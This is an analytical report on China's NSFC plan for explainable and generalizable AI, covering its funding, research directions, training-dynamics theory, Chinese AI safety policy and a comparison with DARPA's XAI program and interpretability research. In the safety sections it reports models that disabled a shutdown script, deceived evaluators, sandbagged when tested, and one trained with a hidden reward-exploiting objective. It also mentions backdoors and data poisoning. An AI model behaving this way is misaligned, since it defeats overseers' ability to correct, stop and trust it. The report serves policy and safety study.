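# China's NSFC plan for explainable and generalizable AI: its place in Chinese AI policy and in AI safety

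## What the plan is and what it funds

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which is under the country's Ministry of Science and Technology, mainly funds basic research. Since 2022 it has run a major research plan on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods" (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法). Each year it opens a call for proposals with a guide that lists the research directions and the number and size of grants. It has published five guides, for 2022 to 2026. The plan funds work on the mathematics of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, which nearly all current AI relies on), new AI methods, and the use of AI in fields such as physics, biology and engineering.

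A major research plan steers many separate grants towards the same few questions. Applicants choose their own titles, methods and budgets, but they must explain which of the listed directions the project falls under and what it would contribute to solving the plan's core problems. Grant holders promise to follow the NSFC's data-sharing rules and must attend the academic meetings that the plan's expert steering group organises. Only researchers with a senior professional title can apply, which rules out most people early in their careers. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary for the university's researchers, lists 17 such plans for that year, on subjects from quantum measurement to batteries.

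### The diagnosis and the three core problems

The NSFC explained its reasons for the plan most fully in the first guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022). It wrote that deep learning had brought important breakthroughs, but that the models were hard to explain, broke down on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error), needed a great deal of data and computing power, and rested on weak theory. It proposed merging rules with learning to end the "black box" state of current algorithms. All five guides list poor robustness, poor explainability and strong dependence on data as faults.

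From this the NSFC derives three core problems, which have stayed almost word for word the same since 2022. One is the basic principles of deep learning. The NSFC wants to know how a model depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, and it asks for three kinds of theory: approximation, generalization error and convergence. A standard decomposition shows how they fit together. Let f* be the true relation between inputs and outputs, f₁ the closest match that a given network could represent, f₂ the network that best fits the available training data, and f₃ the network that training actually produces. Then:

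distance(f*, f₃) ≤ distance(f*, f₁) + distance(f₁, f₂) + distance(f₂, f₃)

Approximation theory bounds the distance from f* to f₁, which depends on the network's size and design. Generalization error analysis bounds the distance from f₁ to f₂, which exists because the data are finite. Convergence theory bounds the remaining error, which exists because the training algorithm does not find the best fit. For the large networks now in use, none of these bounds is tight enough to predict much, which is roughly what the NSFC means by weak theory.

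Another core problem is to build methods that combine rules with learning and do not need large amounts of labelled data. In 2022, for example, the NSFC invited proposals for a framework that would handle at least three kinds of data and cut the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of more than 10,000. The remaining problem covers applying these methods in science, as well as open databases and libraries of physical models.

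### "Explainable" and "generalizable"

Neither adjective in the plan's name translates exactly into English. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated two of the guides, NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) and NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). In both, the translators render the first adjective, 可解释, as "explainable" and add that "interpretable" would be equally possible. NYU Shanghai uses "interpretable" for the same plan. English-speaking researchers often give the two words different meanings, so neither translation is good evidence of which sort of research the NSFC has in mind.

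可通用 means roughly "able to be used generally". The NSFC's 2022 guide explains it as a body of methods that works across fields and settings, and gives speech, images and video as examples. The translator of the 2023 guide points out that 可通用 shares the word 通用 with 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The full term for AGI does not appear in any of the five guides. 可通用 also differs from "generalization" in machine learning, which is how well a model does on data it has not seen. The Chinese word for that is 泛化, which the NSFC uses as a separate term.

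### Where the idea came from

The NSFC had issued a smaller call on the same problem two years earlier. In *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (2020), the NSFC's information sciences department offered money for research on the theory of AI for complex objects, on the grounds that AI built on deep networks was unexplainable. It planned at most ten projects of one to three years, each with up to 1 million yuan a year, for a total of at most 30 million yuan. The call asked researchers to use complexity science to study how the levels and scales of a complex system interact, and to build that physical structure into the data and the model. Much of this approach remains in the plan's work on physics and chemistry, but the 2022 guide puts the mathematics of neural networks first.

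In the same year, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) of Tsinghua University proposed a similar pairing of rules with learning in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"). They described symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, as the first generation and deep learning as the second. Symbolic AI drew on knowledge, algorithms and computing power, while deep learning replaced the knowledge with data. They argued that each copies only one side of human intelligence, and that a third generation should use all four ingredients to become robust and explainable.

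Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the weakness of deep learning included a photograph of the Alps that a network classified correctly with 94.39% confidence. Ten rounds of added noise, too faint for people to notice, led the same network to classify it as a dog with 99.99% confidence. They attributed such failures partly to networks learning recurring local fragments of an image rather than the meaningful parts a person would see, such as a head or a leg. They outlined two approaches. One connects a symbolic layer for reasoning to a neural layer for perception. The other turns knowledge into vectors so that reasoning and perception both happen inside the neural network.

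The NSFC cites no papers in its guides, so any direct influence from Zhang on the plan is a guess, but the plan's wording is close to Zhang's. One of the 2022 directions is to combine data-driven machine learning with knowledge-driven symbolic computing to break the "bottleneck" of unexplainable networks.

### The money

The plan has three types of grant. Cultivation projects are small and exploratory, key support projects go to teams with an established record, and integration projects combine earlier results. The table shows the NSFC's planned funding for each year, in millions of yuan. The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from the project guides for those years, *2024年度项目指南* (2024) and *2026年度项目指南* (2026).

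| Guide | Cultivation | Key support | Integration | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 × 0.8 | 6–8 × 3 | none | 34–44 |
| 2023 | 25–30 × 0.8 | 6–8 × 3 | none | 38–48 |
| 2024 | about 25 × up to 0.8 | about 6 × 3 | none | up to 38 |
| 2025 | about 15 × 0.4 | about 6 × 3 | about 3 × 8–12 | 48–60 |
| 2026 | none | about 5 × 2 | about 4 × 3–5 | 22–30 |

Planned funding over the five calls totals between 180 million yuan (34 + 38 + 38 + 48 + 22) and 220 million yuan (44 + 48 + 38 + 60 + 30), for about 120 to 135 grants. That is about 25 to 31 million dollars at CSET's rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Actual awards may differ. The amounts cover only direct costs, which the NSFC defines as equipment, operating expenses and labour.

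This is not much money, and the 2026 call is small even by the NSFC's standards. By the same calculation, the four other major research plans for which NYU Shanghai gives 2026 budgets come to about 33 to 49 million yuan each, compared with 22 to 30 million for the AI plan. The difference comes from the number of grants and from the integration projects. A key support project in the AI plan gets about 0.67 million yuan a year, close to the 0.7 million in the other four. But the one integration project in the plan on surfaces and interfaces gets about 15 million yuan over four years, at least three times as much as any in the AI plan's 2026 call.

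All five guides omit the plan's total approved budget, its overall duration, the name of the person who heads the expert steering group, and any mention of a mid-term review. This information is also hard to find in other public documents. The grants from the 2026 call run to the end of 2029, so the plan will have supported research for at least seven years. Without an end date or a total budget, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2026 drop in funding is a cut or a normal decline as the plan nears its end.

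### From theory grants to engines and fusion reactors

The kind of project the plan funds did change visibly. Until 2024 the plan consisted mostly of cultivation grants, and much of its list of research directions was theory, including what functions a network can represent, how its loss landscape (the surface of errors over all possible parameter settings) is shaped, and how differential equations can be used in machine learning and vice versa. The list also included safe and reliable AI. In 2025 the NSFC halved the size of the cultivation grants, cut their number to about 15 and introduced integration projects, which took at least half of the planned money. In 2026 it offered no cultivation grants.

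Science and engineering have been part of the plan from the start. By a rough count, they made up five of the twelve directions in 2022 and seven of the eleven in 2026. One 2026 direction is for AI that speeds up the design of stellarators, a type of fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields, and it requires an open database of at least 100,000 designs. Another is for work on biological components that survive extreme heat, pressure or acidity. The team must collect at least 10 billion sequences and then design at least three working components from no more than 100 experimental samples. Combustion in aerospace engines was a key support topic in 2022, and a 2026 integration project on such engines requires prototypes in at least three thrust classes. A grant of at most 5 million yuan can hardly pay for those prototypes, so the winning team will presumably need an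 industrial partner.

The NSFC plan's 2024 guide was the first to include a key support direction on infrastructure for AI for Science. This addition fits a wider policy. In March 2023, the science ministry and the NSFC launched a special project on "AI for Science", which covers basic disciplines such as mathematics and astronomy as well as drug discovery, genetics, crop breeding and new materials. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) describes the project as a follow-up to China's national AI development plan.

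Observers in Germany have read the 2026 call the same way. The University of Marburg's short notice *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises an analysis by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. MERICS's *Industrial policy and technology* page dates the analysis to 4 March 2026. According to the notice, the individual grants are modest but belong to a systematic effort to embed AI across the sciences, which Chinese policymakers hope could also bring progress towards AGI. The fusion and biomanufacturing projects support the claim about embedding AI across the sciences. The claim about AGI must rest on other evidence about Chinese policy, since the closest the 2026 guide comes to it is an integration project on world models (models that simulate a physical environment) for "general-purpose agents".

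### A closer look: the 2026 project on training dynamics

One of the four integration projects in 2026 is still about theory. It covers training dynamics, meaning how a network's parameters and behaviour change during training, and combines topics from every earlier guide. The 2022 and 2023 guides included the loss landscape. The NSFC added loss spikes and scaling laws in 2024, and in 2025 it added "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new data long after it has memorised its training examples.

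A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss (the error in predicting text), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If α is 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the term A/N^α. Developers rely on such curves to decide how large a model to build, yet there is no agreed explanation of why the curves have this shape or when they stop holding. The curves also shift with the hyperparameters, because a learning rate that suits a small model can spoil a large one. The NSFC therefore wants the team to analyse the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (how many examples go into a step)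 and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). From this the team should find the mechanism behind scaling laws and their limits, and turn the result into practical tuning rules.

Loss spikes are sudden jumps in the loss during training. Some runs recover on their own, but in others engineers have to go back to a saved copy and lose days of computing. In the simplest model, the loss is a valley with curvature λ, which measures how steeply it bends upwards. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks as long as λ is below 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01). Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss climbs. Real training often drives the curvature up until it hovers near the limit, a state known as the "edge of stability", which the NSFC lists by name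 in 2024 and 2025. Crossing the edge may explain some spikes, but large models use noisier and more complicated optimizers than plain gradient descent, and the 2026 guide treats the causes as an open question.

The project requires the team to check its tuning rules for scaling and its account of spikes and related phenomena on models of at least 1 billion parameters. The team must also model the behaviour of at least three mainstream optimizers and explain why some converge faster than others. Finally, it must use the theory to design a new architecture, train it on at least 30 billion tokens of real data, and show that it outperforms the decoder-only Transformer, the standard design of today's language models.

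As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The NSFC does not fix the size of the new architecture, but training a model with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens would take 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A single data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about five days. One of the NSFC's 2025 integration projects, on models that separate memory from reasoning, required at least 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 230 times as much computing. In 2026 the larger models are in the applied projects, such as one for pathology with at least 30 billion parameters.

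A university group can therefore afford the theory project and repeat the run many times with different settings, as research on hyperparameters requires. But a test of this size would not reveal instabilities that appear only in much larger models.

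## Safety, trustworthiness and alignment in Chinese policy and NSFC funding

Chinese officials use the same word, 安全, for protection from attackers and for preventing harm by the AI system itself. Whether the plan counts as AI safety research therefore depends on which kind of safety one means, and Chinese policy and funding documents refer to at least three.

Security against attack means protecting a model, its data and its users from hostile people. An attacker may use adversarial examples, put bad data into the training set (data poisoning) or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Privacy research also belongs here because it protects data from people who should not see them.

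Trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) is an umbrella term for systems that are reliable, explainable, fair, privacy-preserving and controllable. It mostly concerns ordinary products, such as credit-scoring models or diagnostic tools, which can fall short of these standards even when nobody attacks them.

Alignment and control of advanced systems are about whether a capable AI pursues the aims its developers or users intend, and whether people can stop it if it does not. In typical failures, a model deceives its testers or resists being shut down.

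The notions overlap, but achieving one does not ensure the others. Encrypting the records used to train a diagnostic model protects patients' privacy but does not help a doctor understand the model's diagnoses. A model that gives good reasons for its outputs might still behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### From trustworthy AI to loss of control

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, set out the second notion in its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, written with a research arm of the e-commerce company JD.com. The white paper lists five sets of qualities that companies should build into their products: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness.

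By November 2025 CAICT was also writing about advanced systems, in a 58-page safety report that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, summarised in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority, because the harm would be very great but was unlikely in the near term, though it still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report's measurements concerned misuse. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese developers and found that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

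The AI Safety Governance Framework brings together all three notions of safety, trustworthiness and alignment. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has issued a version every September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), two bodies linked to the CAC helped draft it, along with research institutes and companies.

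The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

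### Explainability and control in the framework

TC260 sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It classes poor explainability as an inherent risk, and already did so in version 1.0, according to the consultancy page Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*. In version 3.0, TC260 lists it first among the "algorithm" risks, ahead of bias and weak robustness. TC260 writes that deep learning's complicated workings and opaque reasoning make outputs hard to predict or attribute, and errors hard to correct quickly or trace to whoever is responsible.

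The NSFC plan comes closest to policy in its list of faults, which, like TC260's, includes poor explainability and poor robustness. TC260 wants someone to be able to repair these faults and be accountable for them, whereas the NSFC wants a theory of why deep learning works.

The framework also covers deception and loss of control elsewhere. Under "model" risks, TC260 lists models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box, drawing on industry reports, describes a model that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and others that deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being tested. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations less reliable.

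Neither entry refers to the other. In its list of inherent risks, TC260 does not argue that a model's opacity makes deception hard to detect, which is the argument that would make explainability research directly relevant to controlling advanced AI.

The framework also uses "alignment" in two ways. TC260 warns that insufficient safety alignment during training can leave a model without properly internalised safety rules. It also warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal content, a use of the term that is close to compliance with content rules. *AI Safety in China* reports that CAICT found the same emphasis in testing, where Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

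### What changed in version 3.0

Chinese policy addressed concerns about advanced AI before 2026. An earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that the 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework already included frontier risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks. Wen says it also added basic principles for trustworthy AI and more on effects such as job losses.

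The main change in version 3.0 is its treatment of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks) and embodied AI such as robots, each of which now has its own group of risks. Wen says this is because models have moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their actions online can have physical consequences. In the Chinese text, the appendix on managing agent risks is nine pages long, compared with two for the one on trustworthy AI.

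TC260 also writes in the preface that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can predict and control. One of the five governance principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 also calls for research on shared international rules for catastrophic risks.

This is stronger language than CAICT's medium-to-low ranking ten months earlier. But CAICT and TC260 answer to different parts of the government, so the difference may reflect which institution was writing as much as a change in views.

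Much of version 3.0 is still about security in the older sense. The agent risks include stolen credentials, poisoned tools and contaminated memory. TC260 even counts foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, because they can cut off supplies. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the CAC official Wang Zhiwei said regular professional testing was most lacking for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails, of which only the guardrails have much to do with alignment.

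TC260 does not mention the plan in the framework's principles or in its account of inherent risks, which includes poor explainability. The NSFC does not mention the framework in its 2025 or 2026 guide, both written after the framework's first version came out. The plan's clearest link to a legal rule is in the 2022 guide, where the NSFC asks for data-publishing methods that meet the anonymisation standard of China's Personal Information Protection Law and reduce a model's accuracy by at most 1%.

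### Safety in the plan's own guides

The plan at first included some research directions devoted to safety, but later stopped including them. The table counts these directions, using all three senses of safety.

| Guide | All directions | Devoted to safety | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 2 | Attacks, poisoned data and unreliable inputs; privacy |
| 2023 | 18 | 1 | Privacy, with attacks and backdoors |
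| 2024 | 19 | 1 | Privacy and attacks; fairness and reliability ratings |
| 2025 | 17 | 0 | None |
| 2026 | 11 | 0 | None |

Nearly all of this work concerns security against attack. In 2022 the NSFC offered small grants for models that withstand adversarial examples, poisoned data and backdoors, and larger ones for privacy methods such as fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The NSFC merged the two subjects under privacy in 2023. The 2024 guide renamed the direction "safety problems of artificial intelligence" and added a trustworthy AI topic, which covers methods to assess and rate the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models.

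No guide mentions alignment with human values, deception by a model, or loss of control. The word "alignment" (对齐) does appear, but it refers to matching different kinds of data, such as an image and its description. "Control" appears in the 2023 and 2024 safety directions, in a phrase about machine-learning software that interferes with, sabotages or controls a model, which is again a security problem.

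The NSFC still funds related work under other directions. In 2025, a direction on deep learning theory included detecting inputs unlike the training data, and the NSFC also funded work on combining logic with neural networks to make reasoning more reliable. The 2026 guide goes further in its integration project on world models. The team must develop uncertainty estimates, planning under risk constraints and mechanisms for safe decisions, then test them in a robot or other physical agent on at least three kinds of task, with a success rate of at least 85%. The simulated world may break key physical rules, such as conservation of energy, at most 5% of the time. This work could make robots safer around people, but it assumes that the robot has the right goal and may misjudge the world. Alignment research also has to deal with systems that have the wrong goal despite understanding the world well.

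The guides give no budget for each direction, so safety's share can only be estimated roughly. If the NSFC had spread each type of grant evenly over the directions eligible for it, safety would have received about 6 to 7 million yuan in 2022, 2 to 2.4 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. The total of roughly 9 to 12 million is about 5% of planned funding over the five calls. On this estimate, most of the fall came between 2022 and 2023, when the larger privacy grant disappeared, and the 2025 guide removed only the remaining 2 million or so a year.

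### Where the NSFC pays for alignment

The NSFC does fund alignment, through two calls that its information sciences department ran outside the plan. (Its interdisciplinary department handles the plan.)

In January 2024 the department invited applications for basic research on generative AI in *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*. It planned six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan and listed six research directions, including "values and safety alignment strategies" for large models. The NSFC wanted alignment methods that follow human value preferences, generalize to new situations and resist attack. Another direction, on automatic evaluation, included testing whether outputs are safe and harmless. If each direction received one grant, alignment got 500,000 yuan for one year. A single cultivation grant under the plan could be larger that year, but it ran for three years.

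The second call, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), was much larger, with 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 two-year projects in 12 directions. It closed in December 2024. In the call, the NSFC named incomplete governance and safety rules as a weakness of Chinese AI and put three of the directions under "AI governance and safety".

One of the three directions is about testing agents that work with people. It covers safety and privacy risks in how agents perceive, plan and cooperate with each other, and includes research on attacks. Another is titled "theory of intrinsic model safety and controllability". Researchers are to find out why models are vulnerable, partly by tracing the behaviour of individual neurons, and to detect and correct abnormal behaviour. Despite the title, much of the description is about copyright, specifically watermarks and fingerprints that let owners prove a model is theirs.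 The third covers detecting AI-generated content, the principles of safety alignment, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), alignment with ethical values, and fairness.

If the funding were split evenly, these directions would together get nearly 9 million yuan, close to the estimate for safety in all the plan's calls. Alignment in the narrow sense would get part of one direction's 2.9 million yuan share. With as few as 10 projects for 12 directions, some may have received nothing.

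### The national AI major project

The largest sums are in a separate programme, the national science and technology major project on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology planned 472 million yuan for 16 tasks in the programme's 2022 call (*科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*), more than twice the planned funding of all five of the NSFC plan's calls combined.

Safety in this call meant trustworthiness. One task, on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), required explainability to make the models more trustworthy. Adding knowledge to a model had to raise its trustworthiness by 20%, with a statistical significance test, but the ministry did not say how to measure trustworthiness. Another task, legal research on trustworthy AI, covered the transparency, fairness, controllability and accountability of algorithms and had to produce at least 20 legislative proposals,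 technical standards and reports. A 40 million yuan task for young scientists listed "safe and trustworthy" among several goals. The ministry set no task on aligning models with human values, which is unsurprising because the call was published in August 2022, before ChatGPT.

The first public call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), appeared in June. It has six tasks, all on AI for science, and allows for up to 43 projects, with no stated total budget. Three of the projects, competing on the same task, are to build tools that catch "scientific hallucinations" (invented citations, reversed causes, and experiments that nobody could carry out). The tools must find at least 90% of false citations, cut the average hallucination rate in core uses by at least 15%, and handle at least ten new types of safety risk. A model could pass all these tests and still conceal its abilities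 from an evaluator. The task's title includes the word "alignment", but here it means agreement with known scientific mechanisms (机理对齐).

The call covers only the first batch of public projects, so later or closed batches may contain more safety research.

### Did safety work move or stay marginal?

The NSFC may have moved safety work out of the plan to programmes that suited it better. The timing is consistent with this, since applications for the data science and AI call closed on 10 December 2024, six weeks before the NSFC published the first of the plan's guides without a safety direction. The move would also make sense because the plan had turned towards theory and scientific applications, while alignment work on large language models fits easily in a department that covers computer science. By the even-split estimate, the data science and AI call offered several times what the plan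 had recently spent on safety in a year.

The other reading is that safety stayed marginal wherever the NSFC funded it. Both special calls were one-off and short. The 2024 alignment grant ended in February 2025, and the later projects end in December 2026. None of the documents mentions a transfer, and the two departments could have made their choices independently. The plan never included alignment, so the NSFC could not have moved it elsewhere. The topics dropped from the plan were mostly privacy and defence against attacks, and only some of that material reappears in the later call.

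The documents support a narrower conclusion than either reading. Research on attacks probably shifted in part towards large models and agents, in another department. Alignment research began separately and on a very small scale. Whether it stayed that small depends on ordinary NSFC grants and later special calls. Ten ordinary grants on alignment might outweigh everything counted here.

Award data could show whether the plan's safety work moved elsewhere or stayed marginal. Applicants to both special calls, like those to the plan, had to name their direction in the proposal, so the NSFC could publish the number and value of awards by direction without collecting new data. The work moved if the researchers who held the plan's safety grants from 2022 to 2024 went on to win safety grants elsewhere. It stayed marginal if the special-call grants on alignment had no successors or went mainly to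 watermarking and content detection. The most useful figure would be the share of all NSFC awards in computer science and AI that went to each of the three notions of safety from 2022 to 2026. Calculating it would require reading abstracts as well as titles, since "safe", "controllable" and "aligned" can each refer to something else.

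## Explainability in the plan, in DARPA's program and in Western interpretability research

The NSFC's plan, the US military's Explainable AI program and the field called mechanistic interpretability all address the problem that neural networks are black boxes, but their goals differ. The NSFC wants a mathematical theory of why networks train and generalize, along with models that have rules or physical laws built in. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran its program from 2017 to 2021, wanted explanations that help a user decide when to trust a system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a trained network that cause its behaviour.

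Success at one of these can be useless for another. A convergence theorem covers a whole class of networks, so it will not help a doctor who doubts one diagnosis. A heat map of the parts of an X-ray that influenced the diagnosis may help the doctor, but it does not show what the network computed from them or why training produced such a network.

### Theory and built-in rules

Symmetry is the simplest example of a built-in rule. In the 2026 guide, the NSFC invites proposals for networks that respect rotations, reflections and similar transformations by design. If R rotates an image and f is a network that outlines tumours, the rule is

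f(Rx) = R f(x)

so the outline turns with the scan. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples and may get it wrong at unusual angles. The team must rebuild at least three standard components, such as the Transformer, and clearly beat the originals at a similar size. Another direction covers generative models whose outputs must strictly obey conservation laws. Such models are explainable in a limited sense, because anyone can check from the design that one property holds for every input. Whatever the rule does not cover stays as opaque as before.

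In its 2025 and 2026 guides, the NSFC does not define explainability or say how to measure it. For one 2025 direction, on brain-inspired AI, it requires better explainability than existing methods achieve, so applicants have to choose how to measure the improvement.

The theory is more precise. One of the NSFC's 2025 topics is condensation, which Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, define as the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. Take two neurons of the common ReLU type, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If their weight vectors point the same way, they can merge into one:

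a₁ReLU(αw·x) + a₂ReLU(w·x) = (αa₁ + a₂)ReLU(w·x)

Here x is the input, w a weight vector, α a positive number, and a₁ and a₂ the weights on the two neurons' outputs. A wide network that has condensed therefore behaves like a much narrower one. This may help explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still do well on new data.

Whether neurons condense depends largely on the size of the random starting weights. Their standard deviation is often set to 1/m^γ, where m is roughly the width of the layer. For a width of 400, the usual γ of 0.5 gives 0.05, while a γ of 0.8 gives about 0.008. A very wide network with large starting weights can fit the data while barely changing them, but small starting weights have to change a great deal, and the neurons condense as this happens. Xu and co-workers had earlier proved where the boundary between these two cases lies for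 infinitely wide two-layer networks. The effect is less uniform in practical networks, and in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, Xu and colleagues found strong condensation in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first.

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that included Xu tested how a transformer's starting weights affect its reasoning. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that contained a number followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8. The training data gave the correct result for 14 of the 16 possible pairs. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8" the researchers deliberately gave a wrong result, subtracting a total of 6 instead of 10, and they left out the reverse order.

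Models with small starting weights subtracted 10 for the missing pair, so they had worked out the separate operations. Models with larger starting weights subtracted 6, copying the answer from the mirror-image pair. When the starting weights were larger still, deep models failed even on pairs they had seen.

The researchers then looked inside the models. In the copying models, the first attention layer combined the two symbols before the number reached them, and both orders of the symbols had nearly the same internal representation. In the reasoning models, the first layer carried the number to each symbol separately. This is mechanistic work, but most of the evidence comes from comparing attention patterns and internal vectors, and less from altering them to see whether the answer changes.

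On more realistic language tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large starting weights and weak decay. On one task, the gap on unfamiliar sentences remained even when both versions scored over 99% on familiar ones. Because the two settings changed together, these tests cannot show which of them made the difference.

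The paper is probably a product of the plan. Its acknowledgements list NSFC grant 92270001 by number only, but the NSFC gives numbers beginning with 9 to major research plans, and the next two digits show the year of approval, in this case 2022. The paper's subject also fits the plan. The NSFC's 2026 project on training dynamics includes the effect of initialization and why models tend to memorise or to reason. The paper was also funded by the national key research programme and the city of Shanghai, so it cannot be credited to the plan alone.

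### Explanations for users

DARPA's program was about people as much as models. David Gunning, who created it, listed what a user would want to know in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), including why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described the goal as AI that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust, a standard that an explanation fails if it persuades people to trust a bad system.

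Eleven teams in DARPA's program developed methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some built models with a more readable structure, such as causal models, an approach close to what the NSFC wants. Others trained deep networks to produce explanations along with their answers. A third approach is to treat the model as a black box, vary the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple approximate model to the results. Charles River Analytics, the company that led one team, valued its four-year contract at close to 8 million dollars, which is between a quarter and a third of what the NSFC planned to spend in its plan's five calls.

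The teams ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised and online. Turek, who took over the program in 2019, summarised the findings in slides from July 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, which by itself is weak evidence that the explanations were good. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and those that were hard to interpret could make people perform worse. DARPA had planned to compare the teams on common problems but gave this up to cover a wider range of uses, so these are patterns across very different experiments.

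A study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare illustrates what DARPA meant by understanding. An algorithm looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its decisions by showing similar examples. Radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They had learned how the tool behaved but nothing about its internal workings.

Some of the work was closer to security. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding backdoors in image classifiers, and as of September 2020 a person using it did better than automated detectors alone. The work also showed that an attacker can exploit a backdoor without the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker can use it.

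Later results were less encouraging. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a research group's work with experts in online fraud detection and in matching papers to peer reviewers, in which popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance. This need not contradict DARPA's findings, since an explanation designed for one task may work where an off-the-shelf method does not. But it is a reason to doubt claims that a model is explainable if nobody has tested the explanations on the people who will use them.

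### Causes inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability does not depend on a user being satisfied. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for combinations of neurons, called features, that each stand for one thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. If x is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one word, the autoencoder approximates it as

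x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature, never below zero. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one word.

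Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label, which at this stage is only a guess. To test the label, they run the model again and change only that feature's strength. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic described such a test on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

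The same month, Anthropic reported a safety experiment in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective: exploiting known flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it. The three with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. This is strong evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the training data included documents about the flaws, which the teams could search.

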